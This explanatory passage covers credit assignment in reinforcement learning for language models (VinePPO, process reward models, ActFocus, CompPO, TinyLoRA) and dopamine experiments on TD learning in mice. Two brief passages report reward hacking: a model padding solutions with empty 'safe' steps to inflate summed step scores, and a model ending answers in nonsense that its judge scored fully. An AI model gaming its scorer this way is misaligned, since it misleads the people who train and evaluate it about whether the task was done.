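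VinePPO estimates the chance of success from fresh continuations instead of using a critic. At the start of each step, the model finishes the solution nine times, and the estimate is the share of correct answers. Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it.

These estimates are unbiased but noisy. When the true chance of success is 50% both before and after a step, the typical error in the step's credit is about 0.24, roughly half the spread of a single final reward. Once the outcome is certain, all the continuations earn the same reward and the noise disappears. In one solution that Kazemnejad and colleagues describe, a single step determines the answer. Later steps get no credit, whereas under GRPO they would get as much as that step.

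VinePPO was more accurate than both PPO and GRPO on school and competition problems. Each training step took longer, but it needed fewer of them to match PPO's best result:

| Model | Time per training step, compared with PPO | Steps to match PPO's best | Total time to match PPO's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion weights | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion weights | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

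The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated the chance of success, so the comparison is good evidence that more accurate temporal credit can speed up learning. VinePPO also did better on new problems than other methods with the same accuracy on the training problems.

Continuations are practical in mathematics because the software only has to feed the partial solution back to the model. For an agent, the software also has to restore files, web pages and running programs. Zhang points out that resetting such an environment can take seconds to minutes, and that a live web page may have changed since the first attempt. Even in mathematics, reprocessing the text doesn't always restore the model's exact internal state, which adds some noise to the comparison.

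### Scoring each step

An approach that takes less computation is to train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* also described a version of GRPO that does this. It normalises the scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +1.0, +0.5 and −2.0, their tokens get −0.5, −1.5 and −2.0. The tokens in the good first step are still penalised because of the bad third step, but less than the third step's own tokens are.

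The step scores often come from continuations. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, which labels a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. The process reward model learns to predict these labels, so the software doesn't have to keep generating continuations during training.

According to the paper on PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, when the scores of later steps are added up, a model can inflate the total by writing safe steps that contribute nothing to the answer. PURE values each point in a solution by the worst step still to come, so good-looking steps can't make up for a bad one. Finer credit can therefore encourage reward hacking if the model can exploit the scorer that assigns it.

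Other methods try to locate the mistake. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one that uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step in a failed attempt, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest. In the earlier example of a slip in the tenth step, the first nine steps would gain credit instead of losing it. The paper's own method divides an attempt wherever the model's intermediate answers change, which requires no extra model.

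Zhang also reports large gains in efficiency. SPRO, which estimates a step's value from how much removing it lowers the chance of success, trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. AgentPRM, which trains a critic for agents with TD learning, needed about an eighth as much data as a process reward model trained on continuations. But AgentPRM learns partly from its own estimates, so its predictions can be biased in a way that continuations are not.

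### Weighting tokens from inside the model

Some recent methods look for important tokens in the model's own computations. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reason at length before each action. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, only about 4% of one model's tokens belonged to actions and the rest were reasoning, so the reasoning dominates the update when every token gets equal credit.

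He, Zhu and colleagues calculated an "energy" for each token, which measures how uncertain a frozen reference model was about what to write. Puzzles whose action tokens had higher energy also had more variable results, with a correlation of 0.54. The energy of the reasoning tokens was almost unrelated to the results.

The ActFocus method gives reasoning tokens less weight and action tokens more, with the most weight on actions for which the reference model's predictions were most uncertain. In tests on four environments, it raised final success rates by an average of 17.0 percentage points over PPO and 34.6 over GRPO. The largest gains were 65.2 and 63.7 points.

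ActFocus's average gain over PPO depends heavily on one result, in which a small model's success rate at Sudoku rose from 16.2% to 81.4%. Without that result, the average gain is 11.7 points. Part of the gain over GRPO comes from avoiding a late decline in performance, so ActFocus may help partly by making training more stable. Under GRPO, every token in a failed attempt still gets negative credit. ActFocus changes only the amount, so it doesn't identify which actions were good.

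The correlation also shows only that uncertain actions tend to occur in puzzles with unpredictable outcomes, not that those actions determined the outcome. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* instead calculates each token's "counterfactual sensitivity" and gives the most sensitive tokens less weight. The two methods don't directly conflict, because they measure different things, but neither has an independent record of which tokens mattered.

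*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) assigns credit using attention, which determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Its method, CompPO, brings back the critic and passes credit from later tokens to earlier ones. At each token, it passes on a larger fraction of the credit when the model's attention was focused on a few earlier tokens than when it was spread out.

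After training, a model with 4 billion weights solved 61.4% of held-out problems with CompPO and 53.8% with GRPO. Shi and colleagues trained the model five times with each method, and every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. They also tested CompPO's two main parts separately. The result for a standard critic with a fixed fraction follows from the other three and the interaction they report:

| | Fixed fraction | Fraction based on attention |
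|---|---|---|
| Standard critic | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| Redesigned critic | 56.4% | 61.4% |

The standard critic's predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Shi and colleagues suggest that researchers may have moved away from critics because the usual designs suit language models poorly, rather than because critics can't work. Their results support this, although the gains over GRPO were smaller in a separate evaluation, at 4.3 points for the same model and 3.9 for another with 8 billion weights.

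CompPO carries the final reward back only a short distance. The fraction of a prediction error passed back at each token never exceeds 0.9, so at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, reaches a token 100 places earlier. CompPO's success therefore isn't evidence that attention can trace credit across an answer thousands of tokens long.

### What a transcript can't settle

A critic or judge given only a transcript can't always determine whether a step helped or hurt. In Zhang's example, this is because the action always matches a hidden variable that has two equally likely values.

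Suppose a learner studies old records of server repairs. Half the servers had a memory leak and half had a failing disk, but the records don't mention the fault. The engineers could see it. They restarted the servers with leaks and left the others running, and every repair succeeded. Two different worlds would produce exactly these records:

| Hidden fault | What the engineers did | Opposite choice in world 1 | Opposite choice in world 2 |
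|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Restarted, and the repair succeeded | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
| Failing disk | Left running, and the repair succeeded | Would have succeeded | Would have failed |

In the first world, restarting is essential for a leak and harmless for a failing disk, so on average it raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In the second, restarting is unnecessary for a leak and disastrous for a failing disk, so on average it lowers the chance by 50 percentage points. Neither more records of the same kind nor a better judge would help.

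The problem arises because the engineers' choices depended on the hidden fault. An agent that learns from its own attempts and can't see the fault would restart some servers of each kind. In the first world, it would always succeed when it restarted a server and succeed half the time when it didn't. In the second world, the rates would be reversed. On average, GRPO's marks would therefore show whether restarting helped, as long as nothing outside the text influenced the agent's choices.

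Zhang's result is a bigger problem for learners that study other people's actions and for judges that assess one transcript at a time. In this respect, GRPO's coarse credit can be more reliable than a detailed score for every step.

### Why simple methods remain in use

In *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, the method raised a model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. GRPO also needs less memory than PPO because it has no critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that PPO's critic for a model with 7 billion weights needs an extra 112 gigabytes of memory during training.

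This extra computation doesn't always improve results. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Gao, 2025) compared PPO, GRPO and two other methods on school mathematics, using models of three sizes. All four reached similar accuracy, but PPO needed more computation and memory. Gao's own method first estimates how hard each question is, then needs only one attempt per question in the main stage of training. It trained about twice as fast as GRPO. School problems are short, though, so coarse credit should do the least harm there.

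In Kazemnejad and colleagues' study, the critic ranked steps poorly, which helps explain why removing the critic often hurts performance so little. In theory, PPO assigns credit more finely than GRPO, but if its critic doesn't identify the best step, the extra detail is mostly error.

Researchers can also add finer credit to GRPO without replacing it. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, keeps GRPO's rewards and within-group comparison, and changes only the number that multiplies each step's tokens. *Self-Credit* also starts from GRPO. These papers are good evidence that GRPO remains a standard starting point for research in late 2026, but they don't show which methods the leading companies use for their largest models.

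The newer methods are also hard to rank. Zhang found that studies differ too much in their models, data and computing budgets for a fair comparison. A gain of a few points from a single training run could also be luck. Among the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, only one of the 15 on reasoning reported repeated runs, compared with nine of the other 27.

Finer credit also uses computation that could go to more attempts. The same computing budget could allow 100 attempts with one reward each, or ten attempts with many continuations from every step. According to Zhang, no study has systematically determined which is better. Zhang expects more attempts to work better for short problems and finer credit to become worthwhile as tasks get longer.

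## How dopamine carries credit back in time

GRPO waits for the final score and applies it to every token. According to the leading theory of dopamine, the brain starts learning before the final outcome, using changes in its own predictions, as a TD learner does. Recordings in mice support much of this theory, and other experiments show that a pulse of dopamine mainly credits what the animal did in the last few seconds. But some researchers think dopamine has a different role, and one of their accounts proposes that the brain learns by something close to a policy gradient.

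### A chain of three moments

The TD error at each moment is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the future reward the learner expected in its current state, r is the reward it receives on leaving that state, and V(next) is what it expects in the next one. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learner then moves its old prediction part of the way towards the new one:

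V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

where α is the learning rate.

Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, then a click, and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. It expects nothing at first, its learning rate is 0.5, and it doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1). On the first trial, nothing surprises it until the juice arrives. The error is then 1, and the value of the click rises to 0.5.

On the second trial, the click already has a value of 0.5, so it produces an error of 0.5 when it sounds, and the tone's value rises to 0.25. The juice is now only 0.5 better than expected, which raises the click's value to 0.75. The light first gains value on the third trial, because the tone that follows it now has a value of 0.25.

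Nothing predicts the light, so the error when it appears is simply its own value at that point.

| Trial | Error at light | Error at tone | Error at click | Error at juice | Values afterwards (light, tone, click) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.31, 0.69, 0.94 |
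| 11 | 0.945 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.97, 0.99, 1.00 |

Each moment gets its own signal, and the signal moves from the juice back to the light. The errors in every row add up to 1, which matters in one of the disputes about dopamine.

TD errors are less noisy than a final score. Suppose the juice arrives at random on half of the trials, and all three cues correctly predict 0.5. The errors at the tone and the click are then zero, and the error at the outcome is +0.5 or −0.5. A learner that waited for the outcome would apply this random error to all three cues. The TD learner applies it only to the click on that trial, though some of it reaches the light and the tone later through the click's changed value.

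Learning from predictions introduces bias while those predictions are wrong. In the original chain, the light always leads to juice, so its true value is 1, but it gets no credit on the first two trials. A learner that waited for the outcome would have valued all three cues at 0.5 after one trial and 0.875 after three.

Eligibility traces are a compromise in which each error also updates earlier states. If the update halves with every step back, the first trial alone gives the light, tone and click values of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Longer traces carry credit back sooner but make the updates noisier.

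### Catching the signal on its way back

In Schultz and colleagues' monkeys, dopamine neurons responded to the juice before training and to the light afterwards, which are the first and last stages of this process. For years nobody saw the stages in between. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, looked for them in mice learning for the first time that an odour predicted water. They used a longer delay between odour and water than in their previous experiments, and measured dopamine in the ventral striatum with a fluorescent sensor.

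Early in training, dopamine rose shortly before the water arrived. After training, it rose straight after the odour. The peak moved earlier in every mouse, by an average of about 4 milliseconds per trial during learning. At that rate, a one-second shift would take about 250 trials.

The researchers then gave mice with more than 12 days of training water after a familiar odour that had previously gone unrewarded. These mice learned within a session, and the dopamine signal moved back in time faster. Licking couldn't explain this shift, because its timing didn't change consistently and it peaked almost 0.9 seconds after the dopamine did.

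Amo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the shift because the travelling signal is small at any one moment. Their slow sensor made the signal visible by adding it up over time. In simulations, the same smoothing produced a moving peak for a TD learner but not for one that learned only from final outcomes, so the sensor didn't create the effect. Fadelli (2022) reports in *Study draws new link between dopamine-based reward learning and machine learning* that the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* describes the shift in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release.

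Other experiments have found no moving peak. This is compatible with TD learning, because a learner with long traces moves credit from reward to cue almost in one jump. The backward shift alone therefore can't settle whether dopamine is a TD error. The size of the signal provides separate evidence. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, describes a multi-step task in which monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and the monkeys' earlier prediction of that sum.

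### A circuit that subtracts

To compute a TD error, the brain has to subtract an old prediction from a new one. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) searched for the circuit that does this subtraction, in experiments on a total of 74 mice. They suspected a loop between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons, cells in the striatum that carry one type of dopamine receptor.

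Mice were first trained without any natural reward. On 75% of trials, an odour was followed by a laser that activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens about as strongly as a drop of water would. Over many sessions, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the expected stimulation didn't come. Neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor responded more and more to the odour and stayed active through the delay before the laser, the pattern expected of a reward prediction. Neighbouring neurons with a different dopamine receptor did not change in this way.

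The second experiment tested the subtraction directly. In untrained mice, the researchers drove the D1 neurons with seven patterns of light, including steady pulses, a rising ramp and a falling one. If D1 activity stands for V, the TD formula predicts how dopamine should respond to each pattern. With one-second steps, a discount factor of 0.53 and no reward, the error is 0.53 × 1 − 0 = +0.53 when V jumps from 0 to 1. While V stays at 1, the error is 0.53 − 1 = −0.47. When V drops back to 0, the error is −1.

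The dopamine responses had this shape, with a burst at the start, a below-normal level during steady stimulation and a dip at the end. In held-out data, a simple filter with one such subtraction explained 81% of the variation in dopamine release and 69% of that in dopamine neuron firing. A filter with no subtraction did worse, and more complicated ones did no better. Because the mice had learned nothing beforehand, the subtraction seems to be built into the circuit.

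Campbell and colleagues also used these responses to estimate the discount factor, which they put at 0.53 per second. Two earlier studies had estimated it at 0.56 and about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away is worth about 0.2% of an immediate one. At 0.9, it is worth 35%, but a reward a minute away is worth only about 0.2%. Animals' preferences don't decline so steeply over long delays, perhaps because different dopamine neurons have different discount factors and the brain combines them.

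The study's weak point is that the learned signals, the response to the odour and the dip after a missing stimulation, were each only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The stimulation was local and artificial, so natural rewards may recruit something that it did not. In mice trained with real water, a drug that silenced this part of the striatum made dopamine neurons respond much more to predicted water but no more to unpredicted water. This suggests that the region does supply the prediction in ordinary learning.

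In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the psychologist Kauê Costa, an outside researcher, points out that the mice changed their facial movements but that nobody has shown the stimulation altering their choices. The experiments are good evidence that the circuit can compute a TD error, but weaker evidence about how much of an animal's learning depends on it.

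### How far back one pulse reaches

A TD error marks the moment when things turned out better than expected, but the action responsible usually came a little earlier. *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (Tang, Paixao and colleagues, 2023) measured how well mice can find that action. The mice wore wireless motion sensors as they wandered around an empty box, and software sorted each animal's movements into about 34 kinds of action. Whenever a mouse performed the one action the experimenters had chosen, a laser triggered a burst of dopamine about as large as the one sugar produces.

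The chosen action became more frequent after only 10 to 15 bursts. At first, the mice also did more of the actions that resembled it, such as similar turns of the head or body, and fewer of those that didn't. With more bursts, the similar actions became less frequent and the chosen one became dominant. When the researchers switched the laser to a different action, the mice repeated this process and the old action returned to its original frequency.

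Timing mattered as well as similarity. Tang and colleagues looked at movements that had tended to occur just before or just after the chosen action. Early in training, movements became more common if they came during the dopamine burst or in the 1.2 seconds before it, but not if they came after it. Dopamine therefore carries credit back over a short stretch of behaviour, and some movements get credit only because they happened close to the burst. Repetition corrects this, because those movements come before the burst only some of the time.

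The researchers then made the task harder by triggering a burst only after two actions in a set order, with any amount of time and any other movements allowed in between. Fourteen of the 15 mice eventually learned the sequence, but those that had naturally left long gaps between the two actions needed more sessions. The slow learners tended to improve suddenly once their typical gap fell below two to four seconds. They began by singling out the second action, and singled out the first only later, once it was occurring within a few seconds of the dopamine.

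This fits what is known about eligibility traces. According to Tang and colleagues, studies of striatal synapses indicate that dopamine can act on activity from up to a few seconds earlier. A trace of that length covers both actions if the gap between them is short. If the gap is long, the animal has to learn the sequence from the end backwards, much as value moves back through the chain of light, tone and click.

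Within its window of a few seconds, dopamine can reinforce specific, very brief pieces of behaviour. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023) reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rises and falls as mice move about freely, and that it makes movements lasting less than a second more common over the following minutes, even though the mice receive no food or water for them. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, notes that these natural fluctuations were about as large as the responses to surprise rewards, and that the effect of artificial stimulation outlasted the stimulation itself. A mouse may therefore receive many teaching signals before it reaches a single reward.

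### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, 2022) proposes a competing theory, in which animals learn by looking back from an important event to see what came before it. Suppose a bell rings before every meal, but only one ring in ten is followed by food. The forward probability, that food follows a bell, is 10%, while the backward probability, that a bell came before the food, is 100%. In this theory, dopamine signals whether an event is a likely cause of something important, and the brain estimates this mainly from the backward probability. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests and concluded that all of them contradicted TD learning and supported their theory.

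The main experimental reply is *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). Mice first learned that one odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. Two groups then began to receive extra water on trials without odour A, and a new odour preceded this water for only one of the groups.

The extra water weakened the link between odour A and reward equally in both groups. In each group, water followed 75% of the trials with odour A and 50% of the others, so the forward difference was 0.25. Odour A also preceded half of all rewards in both groups. A theory based on either the forward difference or this backward proportion alone should predict the same behaviour from the two groups.

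The mice that got unannounced water licked much less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it shrank. In the mice whose extra water was always announced by another odour, licking hardly changed and the dopamine response shrank less. TD learning can explain this difference. A mouse that might get water at any moment already expects some reward before odour A arrives, so the odour raises its expectations less. If another odour always announces the extra water, the mouse has less reason to expect any during the pauses.

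The explanation depends on how the mouse represents the pauses. The simplest TD model, which has no states for the time between trials, predicts no change in either group. A model with a perfect clock predicts a decline in both. Qian and colleagues found that the best match was a model in which the mouse becomes steadily more confident during a pause that the next trial is about to begin. A theory whose predictions depend this much on the assumed states is hard to refute, although small neural networks trained with TD errors developed similar states from the odours and rewards alone.

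Naoshige Uchida, whose Harvard laboratory took part in this study and in those by Amo and Campbell, argues in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that Jeong and colleagues' model doesn't naturally produce two other results. When his group used virtual reality to teleport mice towards a reward, dopamine briefly rose, and when they teleported them away it briefly fell. When a reward fails to arrive, dopamine also dips further if the reward was 90% likely than if it was 10% likely. Uchida adds that TD learning looks backwards too, since it uses each error to correct the prediction before it.

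The dispute isn't over. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the backward-looking theory, told Mesa that the hardwired circuit doesn't rule out his theory, because his model also involves a difference between current and previous values. If he is right, how precisely the brain assigns credit over time depends less on passing predictions along a chain and more on how well the animal remembers what happened before a reward.

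### Learning the clock

Unlike the chain of light, tone and click, most experiments have no events between the cue and the reward, so a TD learner needs an internal clock to tell one moment from the next. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, argue that the usual models make an implausible assumption about this clock. An animal can't know in advance which sight or sound will predict food, so it would need a ready-made clock for every possible cue, each able to time any possible delay.

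In their alternative, called FLEX, the clock develops along with the association. At first, some neurons respond only briefly to the cue. Eligibility traces and dopamine then strengthen the connections among them until their activity lasts for the whole delay. A second group of neurons learns to fire when the reward is due and suppresses the dopamine response to it.

This suppression can begin only once the clock is working, so the response to the cue grows before the response to the reward shrinks. For a while, the total dopamine released in a trial is more than the first surprising reward produced. TD learning doesn't allow this, because the errors in a trial always add up to the original reward without discounting, as in the rows of the table, and to less with discounting. Cone and colleagues reanalysed recordings from several laboratories and found that total dopamine did rise temporarily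 during learning.

Some data don't follow the order FLEX predicts. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, a 2017 study of mice, the response to predicted water fell within a single session, while the response to the odour took weeks to grow. This is also a problem for simple TD models, in which a single prediction controls both responses.

Qian and colleagues' networks also learned to track time, which weakens the objection that TD needs ready-made clocks. But they learned to do so by backpropagation, which Cone and colleagues consider implausible in a brain. FLEX still relies on dopamine and traces to connect a cue with a later reward, so it changes how credit reaches the cue less than it changes what the brain must learn before it can assign credit over a silent delay.

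### Dopamine as the size of the step

A more radical proposal is that dopamine does not carry a prediction error at all. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) watched nine thirsty mice learn that a tone predicted sweetened water 1.5 seconds later. The water came whatever the mice did, but they gradually got faster at collecting it. A REINFORCE-type learning rule, which adjusts behaviour directly, fitted their progress better than a rule that learns to predict reward and has the same number of adjustable parameters.

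In the researchers' fuller model, a separate signal says whether the mouse collected the water faster or slower than expected. This performance error determines the direction of learning, and dopamine determines only how large the change is. In the three-factor rule, dopamine is the error. Here it takes the place of the learning rate:

change = dopamine × performance error × trace

The two theories predict different results if someone adds dopamine at the right moments. Coddington and colleagues used a brief laser pulse to roughly double the dopamine response to water. One group of five mice got the pulse only on trials when they had started licking before the water came, and another group of six got it only on trials when they hadn't. If dopamine strengthens whatever came before it, the first group should have learned to lick early more often.

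Mice that received extra dopamine when they were already licking did less early licking than mice that received it when they weren't. In the model, a mouse that is already licking has little room to do better than expected and plenty of room to do worse, so its performance errors tend to be negative. If the error is −0.2, doubling the dopamine doubles the change from −0.2 to −0.4, and early licking declines. A mouse that hasn't started licking is more likely to do better than expected, and extra dopamine magnifies the positive error instead.

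When the researchers used a longer pulse that was several times stronger, the result reversed, and extra dopamine after early licking increased early licking. Strong stimulation may therefore have made dopamine look more like a reward signal in some earlier experiments than it normally is. Tang and colleagues matched the dopamine release they evoked to the release caused by sugar, but their pulse lasted 0.6 seconds, four times as long as Coddington and colleagues' brief pulse, which may partly explain why it reinforced actions so readily.

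The two camps also disagree about whether a reward-sized dopamine pulse can teach an animal to respond to a cue. Coddington and colleagues found no dopamine response to the cue after five sessions of training with these pulses. Campbell and colleagues trained some mice for up to 30 days and found a tiny response. Both results could be right if the effect is slow and weak. The case for dopamine as a learning rate rests on small groups of mice and one simple task, and it doesn't establish where in the brain the performance error comes from. But the experiment with the two licking groups is hard to explain if dopamine is simply a TD error.

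If Coddington and colleagues are right, the brain also runs something like a policy gradient. Their model gets its traces from random variation in each neuron's activity, as node perturbation does. In the argument over reward-seeking, we would then be comparing two versions of the same kind of learning, with the brain's version using noisier structural credit and much shorter trajectories.

Policy-gradient methods still need an estimate of how good each action was, as Fox and Loewenstein (2025) point out in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* REINFORCE gets this estimate by adding up the rewards that follow, so the learner has to keep a record of the whole trajectory until it ends. A TD learner doesn't need that record because it can update at every step. A trace of a few seconds can link a tone to a drop of water 1.5 seconds later, but it can't span a morning's search for food. To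 learn from such a search, a brain using policy gradients would need either a longer memory or a critic that predicts reward. Dopamine could be serving the critic in one part of the brain while setting the learning rate in another.

### Hours and years

Dopamine can't directly connect a decision with a result that comes hours later. Passing predictions back through a chain extends its reach, but slowly. If each repetition carried credit back three seconds, a reward that arrived an hour after the decision would need 1,200 repetitions. A chain of a few memorable events, such as applying for a job, getting an interview and being offered the job, is shorter than a chain of seconds, but most people go through such a sequence only a handful of times.

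People connect a delayed outcome to its cause by remembering what they did and working out which action was responsible. Someone who wakes up with a sore back recalls moving a sofa the previous afternoon, and one such morning is enough for them to decide to ask for help next time. A student who fails an exam can trace the result to a choice of textbook made months earlier. No synaptic trace has to last that long, because the person recalls the decision when the outcome is known.

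Simpler forms of this ability show up in the dopamine signal itself. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) describes rats searching a changing maze for rewards. Some changes in their dopamine signals spread step by step along the path a rat had just taken, as in TD learning. Others appeared throughout the maze, including places the rat hadn't just visited, as if the rat had used an internal map to work out how the new reward changed their value. Dudhabhate and Costa similarly mention that the dopamine response to a particular reward falls immediately when that reward loses its appeal, without the gradual relearning that a basic TD model would require.

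Credit assigned by reasoning can be extremely precise, since a person can single out one sentence in a conversation from ten years ago. It can also be wrong. A student may blame the textbook for a poor exam result when the real cause was lack of sleep, and later exams won't correct the mistake if the student never considers sleep.

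## How much a single reward can teach, and why coarse credit still works

Outcome rewards give a language model only a 1 or a 0 for a solution of perhaps 23,000 tokens, so each reward provides at most one bit of information. Yet models often improve a great deal within a few hundred training steps, because they already have most of the skills they need and even a short run gives them thousands of rewards.

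### One mark, at most one bit

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare event is more informative than a common one. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its mark carries on average

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. At a success rate of 50%, either mark carries exactly one bit. At 1%, a right answer carries 6.64 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 are wrong, and a wrong answer carries only 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.08 bits, so the model needs about 12 attempts to get as much information as one attempt provides at 50%. A success rate of 99% also gives 0.08 bits.

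Text provides much more information than a single reward. In pretraining, a model reads existing text and finds out which token came next at every position. Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for his podcast, gives the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is". If the model considers 100,000 tokens equally likely, seeing the word "blue" gives it 16.6 bits of information, while guessing a token and finding out only whether the guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits on average.

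The gap narrows as the model improves, but it never reverses. Patel suggested that rewards become more informative once the success rate passes 50%, but a reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay corrected this. Suppose the model gives "expand" a 50% chance of being the right word, "substitute" 30% and "factor" 20%. Seeing the right word gives it 1.49 bits on average. If it instead samples a word with those probabilities and learns only whether the word was right, it gets 0.91 bits on average, because a wrong guess still leaves two candidates.

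### What the mark adds to an update

Each attempt changes billions of weights, but the reward limits how much the network can learn from it. John Schulman explains why in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A REINFORCE update is a gradient multiplied by an advantage, and only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update can't carry more information about what earns reward than the advantage does. If the advantage can take B different values, the limit is log₂ B bits (one bit for two values), however large the network is.

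In the earlier example, the mark multiplies the signals to units A and B by the same number. Exact structural credit therefore gives the learner no more information about the reward, but it lets the learner use that information better.

The bits from a whole training run add up to little information. Thinking Machines Lab's training on competition mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each is about 660 kilobytes, less than many digital photographs.

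These figures are upper limits, and the argument applies only to policy gradients. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model-based learner could get much more information from each attempt by learning to predict how its environment responds.

### The cost per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning offer a model. Ord estimates that each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining. Long reasoning attempts used more than 10,000 tokens at the time, so an outcome reward offered less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that an attempt at a software task that would take a person an hour or two used about a million tokens. On these estimates, the shift to reinforcement learning reduced the information available per hour of training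 by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token by dividing GPT-4's presumed storage capacity by the length of its training text, assuming about 30 bits per weight. But Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per weight, which would reduce the result to 0.2 bits per token. Even then, pretraining would be about 2,000 times as informative as one mark per 10,000 tokens.

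Ord also warns against reading too much into the ratio. A model may not absorb all the information available, and much of the internet is worth little. He suspects that the shortage of bits limits the breadth of what a model learns from rewards more than the depth.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, more bluntly compared reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work on a problem for a minute and get only one number as feedback. If the attempt succeeds, training makes every token in it more likely, including those in mistaken steps. Karpathy said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and would review a solution afterwards to see which parts had gone well.

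This is a fair description of a single attempt, but over many attempts the undeserved credit cancels out, as it did for "so" and "thus". The problem is therefore high variance rather than bias. Scoring every step would provide more bits, but they might be wrong. Karpathy described a model whose solutions ended in "dhdhdhdh" because the language model scoring them gave this nonsense full marks.

### Learning with 13 numbers

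If a training run delivers so little information, a small number of adjustable weights should be able to store it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. It freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the smallest adapter, of rank 1, has 8,192 adjustable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

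Thinking Machines Lab used rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B on school and competition mathematics, and Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set of problems. Rank-1 adapters performed as well as training every weight. The Llama adapter has about 3 million weights, far more than it needs to store 320,000 bits. When the researchers trained models to imitate text instead, small adapters did worse than full training once the dataset was too large for them.

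*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which makes the adapters far smaller. TinyLoRA finds the strongest patterns in each original weight matrix and learns only how to recombine them. Fixed random matrices determine the possible recombinations, and many layers can share the same adjustable numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one.

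Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, was trained on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when training adjusted only 13 numbers, and to 95% when it adjusted 120. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The rewards from the run's roughly 90,000 attempts could carry up to 90,000 bits, but 208 were enough to store the improvement to 91%.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on harder problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with the number of adjustable weights in brackets:

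| Model | Untrained | Smallest adapter | A few hundred weights | About 100,000 weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (16) | 46.1% (504) | 46.9% (129,024) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (13) | 54.4% (392) | 54.6% (100,352) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 43.7% (196) | 52.8% (392) | 55.0% (100,352) | 59.5% |

The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from another research group, so differences in testing may explain some of the gains. On GSM8K, for example, that group measured 88.2% for the untrained 7B model, not 76%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable weights as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining text included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed their style, such as by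 making solutions longer.

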